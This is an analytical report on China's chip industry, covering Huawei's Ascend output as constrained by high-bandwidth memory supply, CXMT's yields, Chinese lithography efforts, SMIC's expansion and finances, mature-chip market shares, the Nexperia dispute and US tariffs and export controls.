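Huawei's most useful chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese companies stockpiled it before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks that reached China, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung alone shipped seven million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

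The main Chinese replacement is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. CXMT runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, so it has plenty of memory dies, but it has difficulty turning them into HBM. An HBM stack works only if every layer and every connection between layers works, so small losses multiply. If each layer of an eight-layer stack succeeded 96% of the time, 72% of stacks would work, but at 83%, only 23% would.

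CXMT's reported results are close to the lower figure. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's. Many current Nvidia chips use this generation of memory. One source told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026 because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory. Hindustan Times reports that CXMT has also started making HBM3, and that a fifth of the output is usable.

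*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line is producing anything.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly into HBM. Memory prices have soared, and in the first half of 2026 it made a gross margin of 85% on its main business, ordinary DRAM. When it uses a wafer for HBM instead, it gives up some of that profit, and most of the HBM it makes is defective. Beijing may have to push CXMT to switch.

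### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI worked out how many chips Huawei could make in 2026 from the memory it could get. Its median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, up from 800,000 in 2025:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably close to the type in phones |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
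| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these chips avoid the shortage because they don't use true HBM. The 950PR handles prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's text before it starts to answer. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data, so slow memory does less harm there than when the model is writing. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM, but a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor to be HBM. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even one million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models.

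Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's total output would have only 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Using the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei raises this to only 6%.

The figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory may be too high, because CXMT seems to have made little HBM by November. Excluding all of them would lower Huawei's share only to about 3.3%.

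Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 processors. A new Huawei system is due to link 8,192. But CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, and in the largest system, distant chips share connections that can become congested. The largest system still suits some models, particularly those that divide their work among many small parts, if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

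Huawei's software has been a weakness. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Ascends have done better at running finished models. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on them, and Tom's Hardware credits V4 with much of the surge in orders for Huawei's chips.

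### From a memory shortage to a performance gap

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, which shows what it could sustain without its stockpile. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. The two advantages multiply:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

By 2028 CXMT should be making much more HBM and wasting less of it, which would shrink Nvidia's memory advantage over Huawei to 11-fold. But Nvidia would also have moved to much faster chips, raising its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to nine-fold, so more memory alone would no longer let Huawei catch up. Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

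Huawei has published plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, which would give the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's N+4 process should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so little of that gain can come from SMIC. Huawei would have to use larger dies, which lowers yield, or put more dies in a package, which makes each failed package more expensive. If it succeeds, the 970 will roughly match the B200, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024.

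### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two or more dies and bonds them face to face. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area. It also lets signals travel a short distance vertically instead of a long one across the die, so the chip can run faster or use less power. China has strong packaging firms, and US export controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment.

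Huawei is starting with phones. Its Mate 90 Pro Max, introduced in October 2026, has a processor made this way, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei reports 54% greater density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher top speed. It measured the power and speed gains at different settings, so a user can't get both at once.

AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips. A stack fails if either die is bad, so the yields multiply. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone dies and 12% of large AI dies work, so about half of two-die phone stacks would work but only about 1% of AI stacks. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on a 1.6-nanometre process.

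Huawei says LogicFolding will give it the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It calculates that density by counting the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to an AMD chip due in 2026 and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million.

### What could overturn the forecast

Epoch AI's forecast assumes that CXMT will raise its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of that output will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. The model allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip, and assumes that CXMT reaches each year's capacity figure only at the end of that year. Together, these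 two timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

If SMIC's wafers or the packaging plants run short before memory does, Huawei will make fewer chips than Epoch AI expects. Some other possibilities would help it:

- **Faster growth in Chinese memory.** In an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should already be making in 2028.
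- **More smuggling.** If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.
- **AI methods that need less memory bandwidth.** Huawei could then use slower memory in more of its chips. Nvidia would benefit too.

Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 if measured by memory bandwidth, compared with about 1% if measured by arithmetic. Bandwidth is probably a fairer measure for running chatbots, but even by that measure Nvidia's output would be about 30 times Huawei's.

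Relaxing the American controls on HBM could have a larger effect than any of these in the near term. Beijing asked Washington to do this in the 2025 trade talks, and did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory for all the dies it could get, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply that each 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, so these would equal about four million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. The estimate relies on SemiAnalysis's high figure for SMIC's capacity, but it helps explain why Beijing made this request.

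### China's own lithography machines

EUV machines would let SMIC print denser chips in fewer steps. Epoch AI assumes that China will not have usable ones until after 2030. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but as of December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

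ASML's experience suggests that even 2030 may be early for mass production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips followed in 2019. China already knows that the method works and has people who have done it before. But an EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. The Shenzhen team has struggled to match those made by Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. It also took parts from old ASML machines, which would be hard to do for a whole fleet of machines.

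Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, showed a separate EUV light source in October 2026 and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. It produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A weak source means long exposures and few wafers an hour. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable machine within a decade. One suggested that the publicity was partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls were pointless. Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, has confirmed that China is developing an EUV machine, without saying when it will be ready.

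China is closer to replacing its imported DUV machines. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun producing immersion machines, the kind SMIC needs for multipatterning. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The machines need more testing and are well behind ASML's. They may also still depend partly on foreign suppliers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. For now, the Chinese machines are mainly a backup in case ASML has to stop selling or servicing its own.

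### How Chinese suppliers can dominate their home market

In December 2025 the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce (2025) forecast that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. By August 2026, TrendForce's *China's AI Chip Makers Make Waves* had raised that forecast to nearly 90%. Both forecasts are compatible with Epoch AI's figure that Huawei makes under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because TrendForce compares Chinese production with chips sold in China, a much smaller total than the worldwide Nvidia sales Epoch AI uses.

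Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's own AI computing production. On that basis, all Chinese companies together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output. The whole Chinese market would be 2.2 million if these companies supplied half of it, or 1.2 million if they supplied 90%.

A market share can also rise without any increase in production. If Chinese and foreign companies each sell a million chips, and foreign sales then fall to 110,000 while Chinese sales stay the same, the Chinese share rises from 50% to 90%. This probably explains much of TrendForce's revision. Its December forecast gave nearly 30% of the market to imports such as the H200, and Beijing then kept most of the H200s out. But Chinese production has also grown quickly. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies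 will ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, but still have only about 13% of the world market.

Other estimates of the domestic share are lower, partly because they measure different things. By the research firm IDC's count, Chinese suppliers accounted for 41% of about four million cards in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). In a Bloomberg survey reported in July 2026, executives said Chinese products took 30% of their AI chip budgets and expected 46% over the next 12 months (TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*). The bank UBS thinks Chinese suppliers could reach nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, while TrendForce thinks they could reach that share of high-end chips in 2026.

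These shares don't show whether Chinese buyers have enough chips. In 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller rivals raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive. Huawei still expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, based on orders it had already received.

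## How far China has come in mature chips

China has come much further in mature chips than in AI chips. It makes about a third of the world's mature chips, and its largest foundry, SMIC, is profitable and has almost no spare capacity. Yet in 2025 Chinese-made chips of all kinds met only about 30% of the country's demand.

Capacity is the number of wafers that factories could process in a month, whether or not anyone orders them, while sales also depend on orders and prices. A company can increase both by building factories that never earn back their cost. Neither figure shows which kinds of chip a factory can make, or how many of the chips in Chinese cars and phones come from China.

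### A third of the world's mature chips, or half

Most of the commonly cited figures for China's share of mature chips come from the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), Rhodium Group's 2024 study, and the CSIS paper on China's localisation drive.

| China's share | Share of what | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, rising to 31% | Production of mature chips | 2015 to end of 2023 | Rhodium Group |
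| 18%, rising to 31.5% | Market for 28–65 nanometre chips | 2020 to 2023 | Congressional Research Service |
| 34% | Production of mature chips | 2024 | Congressional Research Service |
| About half | Capacity for mature and commodity chips | 2025 | CSIS |
| 39% (forecast) | Capacity for mature chips | 2027 | Rhodium Group |

All but one of these figures are consistent with each other. The 28–65 nanometre band leaves out the oldest chips, but China's share of it in 2023 was almost the same as its share of all mature production. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still used a figure of about 30% in another briefing.

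A third, rising towards 40%, is a better estimate of China's share of mature chip capacity than the CSIS figure of one half. For that share to rise from 34% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, the world's mature capacity would have had to grow by about a third in one year, with every new production line in China. In its *World Fab Forecast* (2026), the industry association SEMI expects capacity at all nodes to grow by 5% in 2026. The CSIS figure is for "mature node and commodity devices", which may include ordinary memory chips. It may also include foreign-owned factories in China, such as the one Taiwan's UMC runs in Xiamen.

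China's share is rising because it is building faster than everyone else. In 2024, Rhodium Group counted plans for new Chinese lines that could process 4 million wafers a month, against 3.3 million in the rest of the world. (These totals are in 8-inch wafers, the usual unit. A 12-inch wafer, the other common size, counts as 2.25 because it has 2.25 times the area.) In May 2026, TrendForce found that Chinese foundries accounted for nearly 70% of the expansion in mature 12-inch capacity, according to Evertiq's *Mature-node foundry prices set to rise as AI demand tightens capacity* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's projection that China's share will reach just over 38% by 2030 uses data from 2024 and seems to underestimate the pace of growth.

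China's position varies by type of factory. SEMI forecasts that Chinese companies will have about 22% of the world's 8-inch capacity in 2026, or 1.7 million wafers a month out of 7.7 million, according to 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席！日媒感叹：成熟芯片赛道被中企卷翻了* (2026). Liang and Li, in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, report a forecast that China's share of 28-nanometre foundry capacity will reach 31% by 2027, which would equal its present share of mature chips as a whole.

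### SMIC's expansion

SMIC added enough machines in 2025 to process another 50,000 12-inch wafers a month, and planned to add 40,000 more in 2026, according to Pan and Goh (2026). TrendForce, which measures capacity in 8-inch wafers, reports about the same increase, 111,000 a month, for a total of 1.059 million at the end of 2025. By the end of September 2026 the total was 1.116 million, according to World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. The gain over those nine months equals about 25,000 12-inch wafers a month, which is slightly behind SMIC's plan. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, had warned in February that SMIC might fall behind because it had bought its most important machines early and was still waiting for the equipment that goes with them.

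Most of this is mature capacity, though SMIC's accounts do not separate it cleanly. Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* says that since 2023 SMIC has reported its 14-nanometre and 28-nanometre sales together. SemiAnalysis's high estimate of SMIC's output at 7 nanometres and below is 45,000 12-inch wafers a month, but even that would be only about 10% of SMIC's total capacity at the end of 2025. Advanced wafers sell for more, so their share of revenue is probably higher.

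Growth on this scale has been expensive. The figures below come from SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026), with wafers in 8-inch equivalents:

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Wafers shipped (million) | Depreciation and amortisation ($ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.44 | 6.7 | 1.87 | 30.8% |
| 2022 | 7.27 | 7.1 | 2.27 | 38.0% |
| 2023 | 6.32 | 5.9 | 2.67 | 19.3% |
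| 2024 | 8.03 | 8.0 | 3.22 | 18.0% |
| 2025 | 9.33 | 9.7 | 3.81 | 21.0% |

Depreciation spreads the price of a machine over the years a company expects to use it, and it counts as a cost even when the machine is idle. SMIC's revenue per wafer shipped fell from about $1,025 in 2022 to $962 in 2025, while its depreciation and amortisation per wafer rose from $320 to $393. SMIC was selling far more wafers but had less left from each one after these costs, and it expected depreciation to rise by another 30% in 2026.

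In 2026 higher prices and fuller factories more than made up for this. SMIC's third-quarter revenue rose 34% from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion, and its gross margin reached 29.9%, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, rose from an average of 93.5% in 2025 to 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In August SMIC told customers to expect "fairer pricing", according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Shipments grew by only 21% over the year, so revenue per wafer rose by about 10%. Some of that increase came from making more valuable chips and the rest from charging more for the same ones. SMIC expects its gross margin to slip to between 26% and 28% in the fourth quarter.

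Customers in China accounted for 90.8% of that record revenue, and American customers for 7.8%. SMIC therefore exports much less than its size suggests. Its growth depends on Chinese chip designers and the companies that buy from them.

### How much of the profit comes from the state

Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, counts $2.72 billion of Chinese government grants in SMIC's accounts between 2018 and 2025, according to UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* (2026). That equals 49% of SMIC's operating profit over those years, and in 2023 the grants slightly exceeded operating profit. Tung's government has an interest in how much SMIC depends on Beijing, but he works from published figures.

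SMIC would have made a profit of about $640 million in 2025 without grants, and Tung does not conclude that it would lose money without help. In the first nine months of 2026, the income that includes the grants was at most 22% of operating profit. The subsidies mattered most when business was bad, which is also when an unsubsidised competitor would have had to cut back.

Grants are not the only support. In 2025 SMIC spent $8.4 billion on property and equipment, but its operations brought in only $3.2 billion in cash. It raised much of the difference by borrowing and by selling stakes in its subsidiaries. State investment funds are among the investors in those subsidiaries, and outside shareholders put in $1.92 billion that year. SMIC's capital spending, at $8.1 billion by its own count, was about 87% of its revenue. At GlobalFoundries, the largest American foundry, the figure was 8%. (GlobalFoundries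 has state support too, including about $1.6 billion under the CHIPS Act.)

### Against other foundries

SMIC's revenue grew by almost half between 2023 and 2025, but its share of the world foundry market barely changed. TrendForce put it at 5.3% in 2022, 5.7% in 2024 and 5.3% in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 5.4%, not far behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

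That line is flat mostly because AI has increased TSMC's sales of advanced chips so fast that its share rose from 64.4% to 69.9% in 2025 alone, while every other foundry's share shrank or stood still. It makes more sense to compare SMIC with foundries that sell similar products. In the market without TSMC and Samsung, SMIC's share rose from about 22% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, and the three largest Chinese foundries together had about 38% at the end of 2025. This smaller market only roughly represents mature chips, because it leaves out TSMC's older production lines and companies such as Texas Instruments that make their own chips.

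The revenue figures below are from Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The margins are from each company's latest results, so they cover different quarters.

| Foundry | Home | Revenue, last quarter of 2025 ($ million) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | China | 2,489 | 29.9% (Q3 2026) |
| UMC | Taiwan | 1,993 | 29.2% (Q1 2026) |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 1,830 | 27.8% (Q4 2025) |
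| Hua Hong Group | China | 1,215 | 24.6% (Q3 2026, listed company only) |
| Nexchip | China | 388 | – |

SMIC overtook UMC and GlobalFoundries in sales some years ago, and its lead is growing. In 2025 its revenue grew by 16%, UMC's by 5.5% and GlobalFoundries' by less than 1%. But UMC earned a profit margin of 29.2% with only 79% of its capacity in use, while SMIC had to run its factories at nearly full capacity to earn a slightly higher one. UMC has probably finished paying for many of its older machines. SMIC would therefore suffer more if demand fell.

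Hua Hong makes microcontrollers (the small processors that run appliances and parts of cars), flash memory and power chips. Its listed company had revenue of $987 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 20%, and 77% of it came from China (Feng, 2026, *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*). Nexchip is smaller and specialises in cheaper display drivers, which control the pixels on a screen, and in image sensors.

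### The same node is not the same product

Two foundries that both offer a 28-nanometre process may be unable to make each other's chips. A plain logic chip needs only transistors and wiring. A car microcontroller also needs flash memory on the same piece of silicon to hold its program, which takes extra materials and manufacturing steps. Radio chips and high-voltage display drivers need their own variants of the process.

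SMIC competes in most of the mature-chip market, but not all of it. Its annual report lists a project to add embedded flash to its 28-nanometre process, which SMIC says is meant to fill a gap in the market for high-end microcontrollers. At the end of 2025 SMIC had shown that the basic memory cell worked but had not begun mass production, while UMC already offers embedded flash at that node. UMC also makes over 90% of the world's 28-nanometre drivers for small displays, and GlobalFoundries has the leading process for the radio components in 5G phones. TrendForce reports that SMIC plans to strengthen its position in microcontrollers, analogue chips and better display drivers in 2026.

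### From glut to shortage

Two years earlier, the worry had been that China was building too many factories. Those with few orders would cut prices to attract customers, and foreign competitors would have to follow. Rhodium Group cited industry reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip had won customers from GlobalFoundries, Samsung and others in late 2023 by undercutting them, and that competitors responded by cutting prices 10% to 30%. Rhodium still found the evidence for a glut inconclusive, because Chinese factories were about as busy as foreign ones and the whole industry was in a slump after the pandemic.

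By 2026 mature chips were running short, largely because of AI. A rack of AI processors needs many power-management chips to convert electricity to the low voltages the processors use, and foundries make most of these chips on old 8-inch lines. Meanwhile, TSMC and Samsung were closing some of those lines. IDC expected world 8-inch capacity to fall by about 3% in 2026 and reported that some foundries had raised prices by as much as 10% (IT-Online, *AI boom propels foundry 2.0 market to $360bn*, 2026). TrendForce expected the ten largest foundries to use nearly 90% of their 8-inch capacity in 2026, up from about 80% in 2025.

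SMIC moved capacity to the chips in shortest supply. In the second quarter, its sales of chips for computers and tablets grew by nearly 40% from the previous quarter, as did its sales for industry and cars, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). Nexchip gained when Taiwanese foundries switched lines from display drivers and image sensors to more profitable power chips, and the customers they turned away went to Chinese suppliers.

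The factories that looked excessive in 2024 had orders waiting in 2026. That weakens the case that Beijing was paying for capacity nobody needed. But the shortage is worst in 8-inch wafers, while China is mostly adding 12-inch lines, where TrendForce saw no severe shortage in May. Ma reports that Zhao expects tight supply to last until the middle or second half of 2028, but Zhao was speaking about the whole industry, and he has a commercial interest because he sells wafers. If demand for AI hardware weakened sooner, the owners of the new Chinese lines would still have the capacity and a strong reason to cut prices again.

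### The self-sufficiency target

In 2015 Beijing set a target for China to make 70% of the chips it uses by 2025. CSIS estimates that it reached about 30%. The government also has a target of 80% by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Mature chips alone could not have closed that gap. They account for about 40% of world chip sales by value, so if China bought the same mix of chips as the rest of the world and made all of its own mature chips but no others, it would be 40% self-sufficient. Going further would require making advanced processors and memory. The 30% figure therefore understates how well China can supply its own factories with mature chips. China missed the target mostly because so much of the market's value is in chips it struggles to make.

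China's chip exports can make it look more self-sufficient than it is, because a country can export many chips and still import most of those it needs. Ma reports that China exported $341 billion of chips in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Customs figures include chips from foreign-owned factories in China and chips imported for packaging. Soaring memory prices also raised the value of exports that year.

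China still depends on other countries for several things:

- **Lithography.** Chinese factories print most of their circuits on machines from ASML and its Japanese competitors. At mature nodes this is beginning to change. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers on Chinese lines, Ma reports. That is a running total, and only about as many as SMIC ships in a year.
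- **Metrology.** These tools measure the patterns on a wafer, so that engineers can catch a fault before it ruins a whole batch. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, names high-end metrology and lithography as two places where the gap remains.
- **Car microcontrollers.** In 2024 China bought most of these abroad. They are hard to replace because each runs the supplier's own software, and a carmaker has to adapt and test its systems again before it can switch.
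- **Some analogue chips.** Analogue chips handle continuous signals such as sound, temperature and voltage. Zhao said that they moved to Chinese production faster than any other kind in 2025, but American, European and Japanese companies still compete strongly for the business.

Some European makers of car chips now use Chinese factories to produce chips for the Chinese market. This increases the number of chips made in China, but the designs are still foreign.

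### Why other governments worry

Part of the concern is that foreign companies unable to match subsidised competitors' prices may stop investing in a product or give it up. Some Taiwanese companies were reportedly leaving parts of the market in 2024. Simple power and analogue parts are the most exposed because buyers can switch suppliers fairly easily, but once the other suppliers have left, nobody can replace them quickly.

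The 2026 shortage can also make the world more dependent on Chinese chips, even without a price war. TSMC plans to reduce its mature capacity gradually over one to three years, because it can earn more from advanced chips. Some of its customers have turned to UMC, but most of the new 12-inch lines are in China.

A dispute over Nexperia in the autumn of 2025 showed the danger of that dependence. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts. Many cost a few cents each, and nearly every car contains hundreds of them. The United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and on September 29, 2025, it extended the list's restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries. The next day, the Dutch government used a Cold War law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared that the company's Chinese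 chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended him soon afterwards.

On October 4 Beijing barred Nexperia's operations in China from exporting their products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. Within weeks carmakers were running short of chips. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico and cut it elsewhere in North America, and Volkswagen warned it might have to stop some lines. Beijing began to allow exports for civilian use after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. But the company's European and Chinese operations remained in dispute, and the European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

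Nobody would have predicted this from the capacity figures above, which measure wafer production, because Nexperia's wafers were made in Europe. The weak point was a packaging plant, and the parts were so cheap that few carmakers had thought to stockpile them. But Beijing acted only after a foreign government had taken control of a Chinese-owned company. The episode is good evidence that Beijing will use chips to retaliate, and weaker evidence that it would cut off customers unprovoked.

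### The American tariff

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating China's mature chips in December 2024 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), dated December 23, found that China's effort to dominate the industry was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It cited Beijing's subsidies, its control over Chinese companies, and targets that those companies can meet only by displacing foreign ones. It also noted that China had already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which the chip industry needs.

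USTR set the new tariff on Chinese chips at zero until June 23, 2027, when it will rise to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days in advance. Washington was seeking a trade deal with Beijing in the meantime. China's foreign ministry still objected, saying the move would disrupt supply chains and hurt the United States too, according to TRT World's *US delays China chip tariffs until 2027 despite 'unfair' practices* (2025).

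Chinese chips already face a 50% tariff from an earlier case, and the new tariff would be added to it. Neither has much effect on the chips Americans use, because most of those chips arrive inside finished products. If a washing machine contains $5 worth of Chinese chips, an American factory that imports the chips to build it pays $2.50 in tariffs on them, while a company that imports the finished machine pays nothing extra for the chips inside. The tariff can therefore give manufacturers a reason to assemble their products abroad.

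The Congressional Research Service lists a tariff on the chips inside imported goods as an option for Congress. To collect it, customs officers would need to know who made each of the hundreds of small parts in a car or an appliance, and many manufacturers do not know that themselves. From 2027, a separate law bars US government agencies from buying Chinese-made chips and restricts their dealings with suppliers that use them in critical systems.

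## How much of the growth in mature chips the restrictions caused

The US restrictions probably caused only a small part of the growth in China's mature-chip capacity. They seem to have done much more for Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools. Nobody has measured either effect directly, so the evidence comes from timing, trade figures and studies of individual companies.

Washington left most equipment for mature chips legal to sell to China, so its controls could have raised mature production only indirectly. There are four ways this might have happened:

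- Chinese chipmakers could not build the advanced factories they wanted, so they put the money and engineers into mature ones.
- Buyers switched to Chinese chips for fear that Washington would cut off their foreign suppliers.
- Chip factories bought foreign tools early, before the next rule could stop them.
- Chinese toolmakers gained customers who were willing to test their machines.

The answer also depends on which restrictions are counted. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* puts the decisive moment for Beijing's chip strategy in April 2018, when Washington imposed very strict controls on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The US then added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Growth in mature chips before the best-known rules of October 2022 could therefore still be a response to American pressure.

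### When the growth began

China's share of the world's mature chips barely changed between 2015 and 2020, then rose by more than four percentage points a year until 2023.

The October 2022 rules came too late to start that rise. A chip factory usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so most of the capacity that opened by the end of 2023 was already under construction when the rules appeared. The share rose by only two or three points in 2024, so growth has not obviously sped up since.

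Domestic policy alone doesn't explain this timing well either. Beijing began its chip programme in 2014 and has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it, yet China's share hardly changed in the first six years. That fits the CSIS argument that subsidies alone were not enough. But the pandemic chip shortage also began around 2020, and it gave foundries worldwide a reason to add capacity. The national figures don't distinguish growth caused by the shortage from growth caused by fear of US restrictions.

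### Money and engineers

If the controls diverted investment from advanced chips to mature ones, work on advanced chips should have shrunk while mature capacity grew. There are no public figures on how Chinese companies reassigned their money or engineers, but their plans for advanced chips have not shrunk. SMIC, Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked chipmakers reportedly aim to raise advanced output more than fivefold, and Beijing seems willing to pay for both advanced and mature factories.

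Some investment reported as mature may be for advanced chips. McGuire lists new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are officially 28-nanometre projects but appear to be working on much smaller nodes. Companies have a good reason to call a factory mature, because they can still legally buy most foreign tools for it. If McGuire is right, the capacity figures overstate the growth in mature chips, and the controls changed how companies described these factories more than what they built them to make.

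### Buyers who feared losing a supplier

Sales figures do not show whether buyers switched to Chinese mature chips because they feared losing a foreign supplier or because the government ordered them to buy Chinese. CSIS does not estimate how much each reason contributed to the shift, or how much came from improvements in the chips themselves.

Huawei has lost suppliers to US rules and is trying to remove all foreign chips from its products, which it would probably do without a government order. By contrast, the industry ministry reportedly ordered China's telecoms operators in 2024 to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

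There is good evidence that the fear is reasonable. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied American suppliers with Chinese customers that Washington had restricted. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) summarizes the paper as finding that these suppliers stopped exporting to all Chinese customers, so a Chinese company could lose an American supplier without being restricted itself. Chinese companies found new suppliers to make up for the loss, but some of these were in other foreign countries, so only part of the business went to Chinese factories.

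### Tools bought ahead of the rules

Stockpiling should produce a surge of purchases before a rule and a slump afterwards. ASML's sales to China look much like this. McGuire reports that China bought 15 to 20 of ASML's immersion lithography machines a year in 2021 and 2022, then 90 in 2024, which was 70% of those sold that year. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. China's share has since fallen, to 29.1% of ASML's total sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

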